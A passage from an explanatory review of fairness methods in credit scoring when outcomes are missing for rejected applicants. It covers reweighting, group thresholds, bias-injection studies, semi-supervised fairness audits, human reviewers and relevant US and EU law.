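Nobody knows which of the people who were never stopped had a weapon, so Kallus and Zhou estimated the right-hand column by weighting the stops to match the city's population by race and police precinct. They assumed that the people stopped were otherwise typical of people of the same race in the same precinct. This is doubtful because officers are supposed to stop people who behave suspiciously, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general argument.

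### Using unlabelled cases to set the thresholds

A lender is better placed than a police force to correct its thresholds, because it has the application details of everyone it turned down. Kallus and Zhou show how a lender can use those details to make the correction, by applying inverse propensity weights to the accepted applicants who repaid.

In the example, suppose the new model approves every good applicant with a strong file and none with a weak one. Group B has 66 good applicants with strong files, of whom the old policy accepted 36, and 34 with weak files, of whom it accepted 4. Each of the 36 gets a weight of about 1.8, and each of the 4 gets a weight of 8.5. The weighted approval rate is 66%, which matches the true rate among all 100 good applicants.

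Four people now represent 34, so the correction is as fragile as reweighting during training. It also requires the same conditions, MAR and some chance of acceptance for every kind of applicant. But the lender has fewer quantities to estimate, since it needs one threshold per group rather than a whole model.

Chzhen and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, also set group thresholds after training with the help of unlabelled cases. Predictions can stand in for outcomes here, as they do in FaiRS. If p(x) is the predicted chance of repayment, a group's approval rate among good applicants is approximately

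[sum of p(x) over approved applicants] / [sum of p(x) over all applicants]

With many applicants and few known outcomes, this is much more stable than counting repaid loans, but the predictions have to be right on average for the people who were refused. Suppose a group has 100 strong applicants, of whom 80 would repay, and 100 weak ones, of whom 40 would repay. If the model approves only the strong applicants, it approves 80 of the 120 people who would repay, or 67%. If it wrongly predicts that only 20% of the weak applicants would repay, the formula gives 80 out of 100, or 80%. Underestimating repayment among the people it refuses therefore makes the model look fairer to them. De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, point out that Chzhen and colleagues assume the labelled data are unbiased, an assumption that selective labels violate.

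### Two studies that seem to disagree

When everyone's outcome is known, the evidence for adjusting thresholds after training is strong. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, evaluated more than 11,000 models on 11 prediction tasks from six data sets. In every case, they could match any of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates by adjusting the most accurate model's decisions after training. A lender with outcomes for everyone would therefore have little reason to complicate its training to equalise error rates.

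Legast and colleagues found almost the opposite when the data were biased. They started from records of students in Portugal and at the Open University, chosen because men and women passed at nearly equal rates, and treated these records as fair. They then added one kind of bias at a time, trained models on the biased version and tested them on the original. Besides wrong labels, they studied three forms of selection:

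- Random selection removes members of one group at random.
- "Self-selection" removes mostly the weaker members of one group, as when a lender demands more of that group.
- "Malicious" selection removes successful members of one group and unsuccessful members of the other.

Random selection did little harm beyond shrinking the data. The table summarises their ratings for the other types of bias. "Restores" means results came close to those of a model trained on fair data, and "harms" means the method added substantial unfairness.

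| Method | Applied | Wrong labels | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing by group and outcome | Before training | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Leaving out group membership | Before training | Helps | Restores | Restores |
| Relabelling borderline training cases | Before training | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Equalised odds adjustment | After training | No help | No help | No help |
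| Equalised odds, keeping scores calibrated | After training | No help | Harms | Harms |
| Changes near the cutoff, for demographic parity | After training | Restores | Harms | Harms |
| Changes near the cutoff, for equal opportunity | After training | Mixed | Mixed | Harms |
| Changes near the cutoff, for average odds | After training | Mixed | Mixed | No help |

(Average odds is a looser form of equalised odds.)

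Of these, self-selection most resembles a lender with a stricter standard for one group, and no post-training method helped with it. The weaker members of that group are missing from the records, so the group looks better than it is and a model may already favour it. Changing decisions near the cutoff can only favour it further, because the method assumes that the designated group is disadvantaged. The results fit Favier and colleagues' analysis, in which a correction works only if the bias in the data does not distort the measure that the correction optimises.

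The two studies are compatible. Post-training methods reach a target efficiently, but Legast and colleagues used a target measured on biased records. The same methods might have done well if the adjustments had been set using a small representative sample.

There are other reasons not to conclude from the table that training-time correction works better. Reweighing and leaving out group membership suit data in which the groups truly succeed equally often, and the researchers chose their data for that property. Their version of the equalised odds adjustment used yes-or-no predictions, which contain less information than scores. Selection, unless it was extreme, also did little damage to uncorrected models when the data set was large and the features predicted success well, but it did much more when the researchers kept only nine less informative features.

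Legast and colleagues conclude that selection bias is more of a problem for evaluating models than for training them. Kozodoi and colleagues reached a similar view about credit scoring, where better evaluation helped more than reject inference.

### Whether reject inference would do better

Legast and colleagues did not test reject inference. They removed cases entirely, whereas a lender keeps the features of the people it rejects. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, comes closer to lending by using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, but does not test reject inference either. The study compares reweighing, changes near the cutoff, and adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot easily recover group membership from its output.

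A logistic regression without protected attributes accepted the disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of the other group, and a more accurate neural network did so at 0.58 times. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. The ratio depends only on decisions, so it can be calculated for all applicants. The AUC is less certain because it also depends on who defaulted, and only applicants who received loans can default. The study reports a default rate of 15.2%, but unless the outcomes of refused applicants came from another source, the small loss of AUC applies only to accepted applicants.

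A direct comparison would need the outcomes and group membership of people the lender normally rejects. Researchers could then train one model with reject inference and one without, set each model's thresholds once using accepted applicants and once using a representative sample, and test all four versions on all applicants. Kallus and Zhou's simulation suggests that the sample used to set thresholds might affect equal opportunity more than the training method does, at least when the model already ranks applicants well. Thresholds cannot fix a poor ranking, though. If a model cannot tell good applicants from bad ones in group B, lowering that group's threshold lets in more of both.

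### Audits that use unlabelled cases

An audit doesn't change decisions, but it can show whether a correction worked. In Legast and colleagues' experiments, audits on biased records were misleading. With malicious selection, the methods that improved both fairness and accuracy on fair data appeared, on the biased records, to reduce accuracy and leave the gap between groups unchanged. The methods that appeared to close the gap had biased decisions against the other group. A lender choosing a method by its own records would have picked one of the harmful ones.

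Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, use unlabelled cases to make audits more precise. Their method, Infairness, works separately in each group:

1. Fit a regression on the labelled cases that predicts the outcome from the model's score, its decision and any other useful information.
2. Use the regression to fill in the outcomes of the unlabelled cases.
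3. Calculate the fairness measure from the filled-in outcomes.

The lender would have some protection against the apparent circularity of filling in outcomes. The regression includes the model's decision, so its errors average out among the people the model approved, and separately among those it refused. The audit therefore gives the right answer in large samples even when the regression has the wrong form.

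The method was tested on hospital records, in an audit of a model that identifies patients with depression. Experts had labelled 416 patients, and another 26,925 were unlabelled. Adding the unlabelled patients reduced the variance of the estimates by up to 64%, as much as having 2.75 times as many labels would. With labelled patients alone, the model seemed 8.5 points more accurate for non-white patients than for white ones, but the uncertainty interval included zero. With the unlabelled patients added, the estimated gap was 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 17.4.

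The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a simple random sample, a condition called missing completely at random (MCAR). A lender's accepted applicants are not a random sample, so the regression's errors would average out only among them, and adding unlabelled cases would make the wrong answer look more precise. In the band of 200 applicants, the method would fill in a repayment rate of 85% for the rejected applicants, when their true rate is 55%.

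The method would be useful to a lender that accepts some applicants at random, because their outcomes are a random sample of the outcomes it would otherwise be missing. If unlabelled cases helped as much here as they did for the hospital estimate that gained most, 200 such loans would be as informative as about 550 without unlabelled cases.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues try to audit without random labels. They assume that the people with each outcome fall into several overlapping types, and that selection changes how common each type is but not what its members look like. A version of the EM algorithm estimates the types from labelled and unlabelled cases, and the audit then weights the labelled cases so that each type matches its share of the population. This allows some departures from MAR, because the repayment rate at a given X can differ between accepted applicants and everyone else.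 The method requires an unlabelled sample that represents the whole population, which a lender has.

In simulations with strong selection, uncorrected fairness estimates had average errors as high as 0.25 to 0.4, on measures where 1 is the largest possible gap. The corrected estimates were much closer, and their errors grew only slightly as selection got stronger. But the simulated data followed the assumed model, with bell-shaped types, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of types. A lender with a hard cutoff would violate the assumption that accepted members of a type look like the rest. If the cutoff falls within a type, the lender accepts only that type's high scorers, as with the defaulters in Feelders's illustration.

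*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) describes a remedy that depends less on assumptions. Its models predict the results of laboratory tests so that doctors can skip unnecessary ones, but a skipped test has no result to check the prediction against. To audit the models, the researchers added some randomness to the alerts that doctors receive and weighted the observed results to account for it. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance without assuming that the records contained everything that influenced the doctors.

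### What a second reviewer can and cannot add

Human reviewers can help most when they have relevant information that the model lacks, such as a letter explaining a missed payment. Reviewers who see only the features and the score have no new information about the applicant, though they may catch data errors.

Judging whether reviewers help also requires outcomes. Suppose a model rejects 1,000 loan applicants and reviewers reverse 100 of these decisions. If 85 of the 100 repay and the lender breaks even at 80%, the reviewers may have chosen well. It could also be that 85% of all 1,000 would have repaid, in which case the reviewers chose no better than chance and the cutoff was too strict. If the lender also accepted 100 of the other 900 at random and 70 repaid, it would have evidence that the reviewers can pick out good applicants, although the 15-point difference would have a margin of error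 of about 12 points.

Repeating the check for each group would require more loans. Without it, a lender could not tell whether its reviewers were correcting the model's mistakes about a group or adding their own. Comparing reversal rates between groups is easy but inconclusive, because a group with more wrongly refused applicants should have more reversals.

Second review also affects the next round of training. Reviewers may act on information that is not on file, which would make the new outcomes MNAR given the recorded features. The lender can limit this by recording the reasons for each reversal in a form the next model can use. If it assigns cases to reviewers at random, differences in their leniency can also help narrow the range of possible default rates among refused applicants.

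### Where the law limits the choice

Group thresholds use a person's group at the moment of decision, so two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race or sex. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, prohibit lenders from discriminating on either ground, so a lender there cannot simply adopt Hardt and colleagues' thresholds for race. A fairness penalty like the one Wick and colleagues used needs group membership only during training, and the finished model can give the same answer to applicants with identical files. This makes the penalty easier to defend, but it may still be unlawful because the lender used group membership to shape the model.

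Audits also need data on group membership. Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, with exceptions that include mortgage applications and certain tests of a lender's own compliance. For other loans, auditors often have to rely on inferred race.

The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. As adopted in 2024, it lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. This provision suits audits and training-time corrections better than thresholds that vary by ethnicity, which would require every applicant's ethnicity throughout the system's use. The Act also requires that people can oversee such systems and override their output, so using reject inference would not allow a lender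 to drop human oversight.

In November 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B, and the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A lender should therefore check which versions are in force before choosing a method that uses group membership.
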